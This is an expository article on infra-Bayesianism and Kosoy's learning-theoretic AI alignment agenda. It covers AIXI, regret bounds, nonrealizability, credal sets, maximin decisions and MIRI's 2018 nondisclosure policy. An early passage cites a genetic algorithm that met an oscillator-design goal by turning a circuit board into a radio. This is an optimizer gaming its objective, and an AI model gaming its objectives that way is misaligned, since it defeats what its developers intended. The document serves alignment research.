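# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda as alignment theory developed in public

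## Agent-foundations theory and how it was shared before 2018

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can hold. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it, mostly in posts on a public web forum. It is the best-known part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's program to develop a theory of intelligent agents precise enough to support proofs about AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Infra-Bayesianism and the wider agenda belong to agent foundations, theoretical research on what an intelligent agent is and how it should reason and decide. Much of that research has come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

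Agent foundations research produces definitions and theorems, but very little software. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defended this focus on theory with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without having it in mind, it is hard to explain why a practical shortcut deserves confidence. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence by first stating the problem that an intelligent agent solves and then, once such systems exist, explaining why a particular system solves it.

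They did not think testing could fill the gap. In one of their examples, a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. They granted that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but argued that this order is too risky where mistakes kill people. The chess analogy shows that an ideal nobody can build may still be useful. But the rules of chess fit on a page, and the analogy doesn't show that general intelligence has such an ideal.

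### The Bayesian agent and AIXI

The field starts from an agent that reasons by Bayesian probability. The agent has a list of environments it might be in and gives each one a weight, its probability before any evidence comes in. These weights make up the prior. After an observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, describes this procedure as a generalization of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation, in which the weight of an environment that excluded the observation falls to zero and the other weights rise or fall. To choose its actions, the agent considers each possible policy (a rule for what to do after any history of observations) and calculates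 its expected utility, which is the average of the rewards the agent would collect in each environment, using the current weights. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

In AIXI, a model that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, the list contains every environment that a computer program could generate. A program *n* bits long gets the weight 2^(−n), so simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and the method is a strong predictor. If a computable process generates the data, and a forecaster who knew that process would make *E* errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus a term of the order of √*E*.

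Nobody can run AIXI, though. Finding the prior probability of a string of observations requires adding up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with that string. Some programs run forever without getting that far, and no general procedure can tell which. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that, as a result, no algorithm can compute the probability in finitely many steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter called this AIXI's major drawback and described the model as "only asymptotically computable". Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that even this description was too strong, because no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting such a tie is harder than choosing between the actions. A program's guesses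 can eventually settle on the choices of an agent that accepts slightly less than the best value, provided the model's definition of long-run value is also changed, but nobody can know how long the program must run before its guesses are good.

### Regret and realizability

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. Suppose a learner bets on every toss of a coin and wins one point for each correct call. It initially considers it equally likely that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. So the learner calls whichever side has come up more often, and guesses when heads and tails are tied.

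If the 70% hypothesis is true, someone who knew it would call heads every time. The learner will sometimes call tails, losing an average of 0.4 points each time, but it eventually stops making this mistake. Its expected regret never exceeds 1.25 points, however long the game lasts. A theorem that sets such a limit is called a regret bound.

If the same learner bets on a third coin, rigged to alternate between heads and tails, it wins a quarter of its bets, half of what blind guessing would win. After every head, heads is one ahead, so the learner calls heads and loses. After every tail, the count is level, so it guesses. More evidence does not help, because the odds only alternate between 1 and 7/3. The learner would do better to pick one of its two false hypotheses and stick to it. An ordinary fair coin can instead make the learner almost certain of a false hypothesis. Once heads leads by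 100, which can easily happen within 10,000 tosses, the learner's odds for the 70% hypothesis exceed 10^36 to one.

A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, and nonrealizable otherwise. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI alignment research, Kosoy explained that theorems guarantee good predictions in the realizable case, but that most of these guarantees no longer hold in the nonrealizable case. Some still hold if the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she considers that assumption unrealistic too.

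A real agent cannot always add the missing hypothesis, such as the third coin, to its list, because the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is smaller than its environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. It also needs enough computing power to work with all its hypotheses, so each of them has to be simpler than the agent. AIXI extends the list as far as it can, to an enormous set of computable environments, and Leike and Hutter regard the assumption that this set contains the truth as "rather weak". Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, finds the same difficulty in AIXI, because a world that contains a second AIXI is not computable. Kosoy's argument is the stronger one, at least if the theory is meant for agents that have to deal with others of their own kind.

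### From an email group to the Alignment Forum

MIRI published its list of open problems on December 23, 2014, with six supporting papers on subjects ranging from decision theory to how a machine might learn human values. The list, by Soares and Fallenstein, was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI named the agenda "Agent Foundations" only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, according to a note it added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

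Researchers had been discussing these problems in a closed email group on decision theory and on LessWrong, a group blog where such research was never entirely on topic. In late 2014 MIRI set up a forum for it. The first post, *Welcome!*, explained that MIRI had not written up some of its results because a stand-alone report would have needed pages of motivation, whereas the forum's readers already knew the background. At first anyone could read the forum but only invited people could post. MIRI launched it publicly as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on March 18, 2015, with the post *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, and opened it to more contributors. *Welcome, new contributors!* described the aim as high-quality mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join directly.

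The LessWrong team built its successor, the Alignment Forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page dates the beta version to July 10, 2018 and the official launch to October 29, a few weeks before MIRI announced that it would keep new results internal by default. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, wrote that MIRI had maintained the old forum "for the past two years", but judging by the date of MIRI's own launch notice, it had been more than three and a half. The new site imported everything from the old one and forwarded the old addresses. It also covered a wider range of topics, since agent foundations was by then only one of several approaches to alignment. Only members could post, as before, but every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote good comments to the Alignment Forum.

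The main attraction of this arrangement for authors was speed. They could publish a post the day they finished it, receive replies underneath, and correct the text later. In the comments on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, one user of the beta version expected parts of these posts to end up in papers and asked for an easier way to copy the formulas. But a commenter on *Welcome!* had warned in the forum's first days that mathematical discussion is slow, because proposals take so long to write and digest, and urged people not to lose heart if nobody seemed to be reading.

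Unlike a journal, a forum doesn't require anyone to check a proof, either before or after it appears. Forum posts also carry little weight with academics or with funders who want an expert opinion. In 2016, while deciding on a grant to MIRI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recruited its own reviewers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, counts four in-house advisers and eight outsiders. They assessed three papers, and Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that at least one, on formal proof systems that reason about themselves, had already appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference. A loose collection of forum posts would presumably have been harder to send out for review.

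### Kosoy and Appel before infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy worked in software engineering for over 15 years and began alignment research around 2016, by AXRP's account, later becoming a MIRI research associate and doing the research full-time. An early paper deals with a limitation that AIXI ignores, namely that thinking takes time. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, open with a car whose license plate reads 7614829. A friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is composite. It either is or isn't, and the plate already contains all the information needed to settle the matter, so in classical probability theory the only possible answers are 0 and 1. But a pedestrian can't factor seven-digit numbers in the street. Knowing how common primes are at that size, and having checked that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the pedestrian can put the chance that it is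 prime at about 22%, and take the bet. (The number is 271 × 28099, so the pedestrian loses.)

The paper makes this kind of probability exact. Let *f*(x) be 1 if the answer to question *x* is yes and 0 if it is no, and draw the questions at random from a distribution with a size parameter *k*. An algorithm *P* that runs in polynomial time, which is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation, is an optimal estimator if every polynomial-time rival *Q* satisfies

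E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions and ε(k) shrinks very fast as *k* grows. In words, no feasible method predicts noticeably better. Under suitable conditions these estimates behave like ordinary probabilities. They are well calibrated, for example, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up as they should.

The paper proves that such estimators always exist under one version of the definition, but only if the algorithm is given a short string of "advice" for each problem size. The paper describes this construction as "rather trivial", since the advice is the best program. A more substantial theorem covers problems for which one can efficiently generate sample questions with answers that are right on average. The estimator then tests short programs on the samples and uses the one that does best.

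Appel's name is on the June 2019 version, but MIRI's December 2016 announcement, *New paper*, credits Kosoy alone. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, was a contractor and summer intern at MIRI in 2018, and MIRI's review of that year lists six of Appel's posts. Several are about oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions no ordinary program can. Theorists use oracles to let agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, which is another approach to the problem of the second AIXI.

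The seed of infra-Bayesianism is a different paper. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, starts from the thought that an environment may be hopelessly complex as a whole and still have simple features. Her example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it. The bits that get copied may follow any pattern or none. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to those bits as well, and will probably get them wrong. Kosoy's alternative is an incomplete model: the set of all probability distributions in which the copying rule holds, with no opinion about the rest. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in it is also in it. (Later work calls a closed set of this kind a credal set.)

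Her main theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true environment satisfies. For the copied bits, the probability that the forecaster assigns to the copies therefore approaches one, whatever produces the originals, even if the environment chooses them in response to the forecasts.

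The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model gets its own gamblers, whose bets make money if the model is true and the prices are inconsistent with it. A fixed-point theorem shows that one can always set prices so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the violations must fade away. Kosoy took the method from logical induction, work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

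She also posted the theorem and its proofs on the forum, as *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*. The two versions seem written for different readers. The post uses the vocabulary of logical induction, "traders" and a "market", and relies on theorems proved earlier. The paper calls them "gamblers" and a "forecaster" and assumes no prior knowledge of logical induction. The post's results end with the open question of whether the theorem still holds for a stricter measure of convergence. The theorem as proved required deciding, before constructing the forecaster, roughly how far ahead its forecasts should be reliable.

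MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced the work that June as a contribution to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can predict a world that contains it. The contribution is partial, since the work does not consider how much computation forecasting takes or give a rate at which the forecasts converge. It also has no regret bound, because its forecaster chooses no actions and receives no reward.

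## 2018: MIRI stops publishing by default while Kosoy posts a research agenda

In the summer of 2018 Kosoy published "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda", a long forum post that set out a plan for the parts of the theory her forecasting paper had left out. It ended with an invitation to other researchers to take up any part of the agenda, with or without her. On November 22, by contrast, MIRI (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because the staff expected a specific benefit for safety.

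The announcement was published under the name of Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. Axios called the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about openness in AI, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). At the time, most AI researchers routinely posted their papers on a free public repository before peer review.

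### MIRI's reasons

The policy accompanied a new line of work that grew out of ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI wanted programmers as well as mathematicians, because the work included building software to test theoretical intuitions. One aim was a new foundation for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI gave no technical details.

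Soares described the purpose of all this work, old and new, as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which he could no more make sense of at ten than the best mathematicians of 1700 could, but which he understood at twenty because he had learned what later mathematicians worked out. He thought AI researchers in 2018 understood words like "optimization" about as well as people in 1700 understood infinity.

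His first reason for secrecy was that MIRI preferred finding new results to explaining old ones, because it thought advanced AI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe and did not know how much time was left.

Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little. Michael Faraday wrote hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's current results to the notes, and saw no point in pressing them on people before someone had found the equivalent of Maxwell's equations. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, MIRI's theory of probabilities for mathematical statements, and MIRI had never meant them to. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the work was for, so he concluded that they weren't getting much out of it. But the Faraday example works against his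 argument. By Soares's own account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept the notes to himself. If an institute keeps its results private, only people it hires can build on them in this way.

Focus was a smaller consideration. Soares observed that early work in a science has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating their ideas into other people's language. He added that many startup founders say the same about working in secret.

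The reason that drew the most attention was the fear that a theory of alignment could help people build more powerful AI. Soares described two possibilities, each with an analogy. In one, the theory resembles interval arithmetic, which computes with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a measurement lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. The method guarantees that the error stays within the bounds, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. In that case, publishing the theory can't speed up AI, and MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible.

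The other analogy is to probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. Researchers still think about their algorithms in its terms, although nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A theory of alignment could likewise lead to new ways of building powerful AI that nobody can foresee when the first results appear. Soares did not claim to know which analogy was right, and he thought this uncertainty was a reason to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

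MIRI held that results too raw to be useful could still be too dangerous to publish, because an idea nobody can use today may lead somewhere in five or ten years. The danger therefore depends on how much time is left before human-level AI. If deep learning was already close to that level in 2018, a new theory would have had little time to influence it, and secrecy would have achieved little. Soares acknowledged this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if time was short.

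Soares's last reason was that several researchers, himself included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long procedure and everyone's support. Participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only before publication.

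This is the best of the five arguments, because it doesn't depend on the ideas being dangerous. Soares wrote that MIRI had benefited even where the fears turned out to be silly. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes only from how the sessions felt to people who had chosen to hold them. The argument also supports much less secrecy than MIRI adopted. To speak freely in private, researchers need to know that nothing will be shared automatically, but harmless results don't have to stay secret for years.

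### The costs MIRI predicted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's own work harder.

1. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
2. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere, who would no longer receive useful insights as they arose.
3. It would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other outside researchers.
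4. It would find it harder to raise money, because donors would see less of the work they were paying for.
5. It would have to bear the social and practical overhead of keeping secrets.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruiting with workshops, internships and a summer program. He was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere, although he also called the loss of collaboration with outsiders who shared MIRI's interests "a real cost". He thought MIRI would probably face the other three drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and no longer regarded outreach as its job, and Soares expected research to go significantly faster on balance.

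### Objections and replies

Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong the same day in *On MIRI's new research directions*, which drew a dozen comments. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for a group that only wanted to make progress on the problem. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolation with teaching him to follow his own questions. David Manheim recognized the inhibition Soares had described, and wrote that people in biosecurity avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack because it might give someone the idea.

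Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI's analysis had left out people who were not yet researchers. He argued that someone who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its work now to find out whether they were good enough, and would arrive after years of thinking along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes as soon as it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would manage without a polished paper. This is a good reply to the argument that MIRI needed to move quickly, because rough notes take little time to write. It is a weaker reply to the fear of advancing AI capabilities, since MIRI believed that judging whether an idea was safe could take years.

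Alexander Turner, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit the effects of an AI's actions, agreed with Hobson. He could see why MIRI wanted secrecy but said it would be frustrating to spend the dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Soares had conceded in general terms that releasing research late leads to duplicated work.

John Maxwell preferred several independent teams. He described a NASA practice in which three teams write the same program separately and the spacecraft follows the majority, because all three are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Separate alignment teams might protect one another in the same way. The NASA method only works because someone eventually compares the three programs, so it doesn't support keeping research private permanently.

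Maxwell also thought MIRI was confusing itself by using the word "optimization" both for finding the highest value of a function and for an agent's efforts to change the world to suit its preferences. MIRI expected to lose this sort of feedback, and Maxwell could offer it only because the announcement used the word in public. Readers had to guess about the secret work. Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like, and doubted that anything able to recognize a cat could be simple. Neither Soares nor Bensinger replied in the thread.

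Within weeks, in December, a longtime MIRI supporter who published a yearly review of AI safety organizations declined to donate that year because of the lack of disclosure. The reviewer argued that outsiders can't tell important secret research from no research. Donors who fund secret work on trust may be fooled by a charlatan, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial incentive to reveal dangerous ideas. One solution could be for a few large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it.

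Kosoy replied to this review by defending MIRI's right to keep secrets. She agreed that donors may fairly judge an organization by its public output alone, but she disagreed with disqualifying it for secrecy, which she compared to judging a charity by its overhead. She also disclosed that MIRI funded her research and said that the policy did not directly affect her.

### Open work inside MIRI

Kosoy was herself affiliated with MIRI, and a LessWrong event notice (2018) for a talk she gave in Tel Aviv that July introduced her as a research associate there. MIRI also continued to publish some of its work. In the newsletter that told subscribers about the policy, MIRI (2018) presented the complete *Embedded Agency* sequence by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski as its new introduction to agent foundations. The same issue linked to several new technical posts on alignment and a set of exercises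 on fixed-point theorems for newcomers to the field. Evan Hubinger, who later joined MIRI, agreed with it that his own research would remain public by default.

The AI Alignment Prize, funded by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, rewarded both Kosoy and MIRI researchers. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the contest, received entries from 12 participants in the round Kosoy entered and gave her agenda the first prize of $7,500. They reported in *Announcement* that Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI won a first prize of the same size in the next round for *Embedded Agency*. The other first prize in that round went to Turner, for work on the topic where he had feared duplicating MIRI's research.

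### Kosoy's case for a mathematical theory

Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the agenda for being much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, and for stating Kosoy's reasons for working on these problems in concrete enough terms that others could disagree with her. Kosoy and MIRI held similar views on the need for theory. She argued that humanity may get only one attempt at aligning a very powerful AI, and so will have little direct evidence for the assumptions it relies on. Experiments on weaker systems will help, but without a theory it is hard to know which results will still hold for stronger ones. She also argued that, with so much at stake, the solution should be as reliable as possible in the time that competition from less careful projects allows.

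Kosoy did not expect to prove everything. Some quantities would have to be measured, for instance by studying human brains or weak AI systems. The design could also include unproven shortcuts, but only where their failure would make the AI less capable, not less aligned. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, compares the role of proof in alignment to its role in computer security. A proof reduces the question of whether a system is safe to whether its assumptions hold, and those can fail, for instance when a user chooses a birthday as a password.

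A tractable mathematical theory of intelligence may not exist. Kosoy remarked that nobody expects to find one for Rococo architecture, but she thought intelligence was different because it is a "natural concept", one that matters for how the physical world develops. She conjectured that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories. She was less sure that a powerful AI could be built on simple principles, but took some encouragement from humans' success in environments very different from the one they evolved in.

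A commenter objected that the human brain looks like the opposite, a pile of tricks that evolution found by trial and error. Kosoy replied that a pile of tricks for prehistoric life should not have been able to land anyone on the moon. Another reader proposed something in between, a large collection of innovations that each help a little with many tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter if we ignore finer differences in performance. Her moon argument shows that human intelligence is general, but the agenda also depends on the general part being simple enough for a theorem, which the argument doesn't show.

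The theorems she had in mind were mainly regret bounds. If the reward represents what people really want, a bound on the AI's regret also limits how badly it can fail them. But the AI cannot observe this reward directly and has to learn it from people's instructions, behavior or reactions to its advice. Kosoy proposed to work out how much information a learner needs before working out how much computing power it needs.

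This agenda was not obviously safe to publish by MIRI's test, because a theory of what agents can learn, and how fast, resembles probability theory more than interval arithmetic. Kosoy recognized the risk in one case, writing that understanding why deep learning works might increase AI capabilities. She expected this work to be good for alignment overall, but gave it low priority because academic researchers were already doing it.

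### The problems in the 2018 agenda

Much of the agenda is about repairing AIXI. One flaw is that it has no useful regret bound, because some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy illustrated such traps in the comments with two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. In one possible world the left button leads to heaven, and in another the right button does. An agent that always presses left goes to hell in the second world, while an agent that tosses a coin has an even chance of hell in both. Nothing an agent learns after pressing the wrong button helps, so its regret keeps growing for as long as it exists.

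Her proposed remedy was delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI sometimes hands control to a human advisor and learns from the advisor which actions are safe. In the comments, Jessica Taylor asked why anyone should assume such an advisor exists, since a person who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't safely take over halfway through the AI's plan to build one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. A sensible advisor would not build a reactor without a written explanation, so an AI that had learned from the advisor would not do so either. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but thought it was an advantage that the transparency would follow from the learning method. She added the diary to the post and credited the discussion with Taylor.

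A longer exchange was about whether learning theory suits such decisions. A civilization can't start a nuclear war to find out what happens, so one commenter recommended giving up guarantees of eventual success and looking for a good prior instead. Kosoy answered that people have already learned enough from exploring safer things to avoid that experiment. She wanted to describe mathematically the kind of world in which the necessary knowledge reliably comes before the danger, but admitted that the question needed much more thought.

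Kosoy's agenda addressed nonrealizability using her work on incomplete models. An agent with such a model could judge each policy by its lowest expected utility across the environments the model allows. Kosoy also wanted guarantees against "daemons", hostile agents that an AI might end up simulating while reasoning. She gave AI self-improvement low priority because she saw little rigorous support for the idea that it would lead to extremely rapid growth.

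### The five problems of 2023

In April 2023 Kosoy restated the foundational part of the agenda as five problems, each starting from a weakness of AIXI or a gap in the understanding of agents like it.

- Limited computation: AIXI is uncomputable, and most versions that a computer could run in principle would still take far too long.
- Guarantees for the actual environment: AIXI does well on average over a huge collection of possible worlds, but an agent also needs to do well in the one world it inhabits.
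- Values over unobserved things: AIXI cares only about its own observations, whereas a person can care about how many people suffer from malaria without ever meeting them.
- The agent's privileged viewpoint: AIXI prefers hypotheses that give a simple account of its own actions and observations, whereas scientists look for simple laws of particles and fields, which would become horribly complicated as descriptions of the light on someone's retina.
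- Recognizing agents: a theory should be able to tell which real systems are agents and what they want, although real agents are not ideal and don't come with a known utility function.

Readers asked what each item on this list had to do with alignment. Kosoy answered that if researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems, and an AI with it is probably misaligned, because its designers would have to hit a small target by luck. The argument depends on accepting that safety requires a powerful AI as protector and that a design nobody fully understands will usually be misaligned.

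The second problem is the largest of the five. It includes traps and a difficulty that she illustrated with a password. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after typing the right 20 binary digits. The environment is easy to describe, and it has no traps because the agent can always start again. The agent lacks only 20 bits of information, but it can only guess, and will need about half a million attempts on average. Its regret therefore grows much faster than the number of bits it lacks, which rules out a regret bound that depends only on how simple the environment is and how quickly the agent can get around in it.

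The remaining part is nonrealizability. A rich theory of it already existed for learners that only classify or predict, but much less was known about agents whose actions change what happens next, especially when several agents interact. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, the simulation never ends. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had avoided this by giving every agent access to a special oracle. But many such oracles exist, and the agents must all use the same one, so their designers would have to coordinate in advance.

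## 2020: Infra-Bayesianism appears as a series of forum posts

In late August 2020, Kosoy and Appel posted their own answer to nonrealizability on the forum. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes five months of work, which began when Appel (user name Diffractor) tried to collect Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short post. The details did not work, and Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases. She came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the proof sketches and typed everything up. Alex Mennen commented on drafts. Alexander Turner and John Maxwell, who had both objected to MIRI's new policy in 2018, helped with the editing.

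Two long technical posts followed on August 27. *Infra-Bayesianism*, the index page of the series, lists several later ones. The authors warned that nobody could read the material in one sitting. They invited readers with the necessary mathematical background to a group reading on a Discord server, where they hoped to find collaborators.

### How one unpredictable part of the world spoils the rest

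Kosoy's usual example is an endless sequence of bits. The even bits follow a regular pattern, and a Bayesian agent has the right hypothesis about them, but it has no correct hypothesis about the odd bits. In a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explained that the agent can fail to learn the even bits as well as the odd ones.

Suppose, for example, that the agent has two hypotheses, A and B, which it considers equally likely at first. Under A, each even bit is a 1 with probability 60% and each odd bit with probability 50%. Under B, the probabilities are 40% and 70%. In fact, A is right about the even bits, but every odd bit is a 1. In a typical stretch of twenty bits, the ten even bits multiply the odds of A by 2.25, and the ten odd bits multiply the odds of B by about 29. The agent soon becomes almost certain of B and from then on mispredicts the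 even bits, although it had a correct description of them from the start.

A Bayesian agent would avoid this problem if its prior treated the even and odd bits as unrelated, because it would update on them separately and learn the even ones. But its designers would have to know in advance how to divide the world into unrelated parts, and nobody knows how to do that for most of the world.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a newer introduction to the theory, gives an example of a Bayesian agent that never reaches even a reasonable approximation. The agent thinks it is watching a coin of unknown bias and starts by considering every bias equally likely, so after *h* heads in *n* tosses it gives the next toss a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as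 the last. At the end of a long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up. The next run then lands entirely on the other side, and by the time the agent has corrected itself, the sequence switches again.

A Bayesian agent's hypotheses all have to be simpler than the agent itself, so it gives probability one to the world being that simple, and no evidence can lower that probability. On AXRP, Kosoy called this a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

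### Credal sets and the maximin rule

The remedy is to let the agent's hypotheses be incomplete models like those in Kosoy's 2017 paper. Each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. If there are only two possible outcomes, a distribution is a number between 0 and 1, and a credal set is an interval that includes its endpoints, such as 0.3 to 0.45. With more outcomes, it is a solid shape in a space of distributions. The part of the world that a hypothesis leaves open may do anything, including things that no computer could generate.

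An agent that acts needs a set *E* of environments, since its rewards depend on what it does. Each policy π has an expected utility in each environment *e*, and the maximin rule selects the policy

π* = argmax over π of [ min over *e* in *E* of E(U | π, *e*) ].

For each policy, the agent finds the environment where that policy does worst on average, then chooses the policy whose worst average is highest. The posts describe this as a game against an imagined adversary called Murphy, who sees the policy and then picks the environment. Murphy cannot control chance events within the environment, so the agent plans for the worst average result rather than the worst possible one.

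If the chosen policy's lowest expected utility across the set is 5, the agent is guaranteed an expected utility of at least 5 whenever the true environment is in the set. It doesn't need to know which environment is the true one, or even be able to compute it. Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. She replied that any average is itself a single distribution, so the agent would again have guarantees only for worlds that its prior anticipates.

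*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the difference with a bet. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. Omega asks the player one of them. The player may decline, or answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, considers this a good bet because he assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth. But Omega knows both answers and can predict what Bob will say, so it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round (1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1).

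Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega picks the question. Her credal set covers every way the choice could depend on the true answers. She declines to answer because any plan for answering loses on average under some distribution in the set, while declining is worth zero under all of them. Bob could also avoid losing by giving up his assumption about cause and effect, but then he would have to believe that his answers change the facts.

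An agent usually has several such hypotheses and a prior over them. It scores a policy by taking the lowest expected utility within each credal set and averaging these values with the prior's weights. If the true world lies in one of the sets, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. This works only if the hypotheses are learnable. Suppose the agent has to predict coin tosses. If Murphy must choose the coin's bias once at the start, the agent can discover it. If Murphy may choose a new bias for every toss, the agent learns nothing from past tosses and no strategy helps. The 2020 posts didn't establish in general which hypotheses are learnable, and regret bounds for broad classes of problems came only years later.

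### The urn and the excluded case

An agent could choose a complete policy at the start and follow it, but real learning algorithms have to update as they go, and a credal set is surprisingly hard to update.

A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Black therefore has a probability *p* between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − *p*. Daniel Ellsberg made urns of this kind famous in 1961. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) uses this one, with red and black swapped, as its opening example of the difficulty.

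The agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and a winning bet pays $1. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, whatever *p* is. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − *p*, which could be as low as 1/3. An agent that follows the maximin rule therefore prefers "black or yellow".

Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The obvious response is to condition each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, which gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + *p*) and black a probability of *p*/(1/3 + *p*). "Red or yellow" can now win only if the ball is red, and the lowest probability of that is 1/3. "Black or yellow" can win only if the ball is black, and the lowest probability of that is 0, because there may be no black balls. The agent therefore reverses its preference. If it is allowed to change its bet after the announcement, it will switch to the one it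 considered worse at the start, and it would have paid someone beforehand to stop it from switching.

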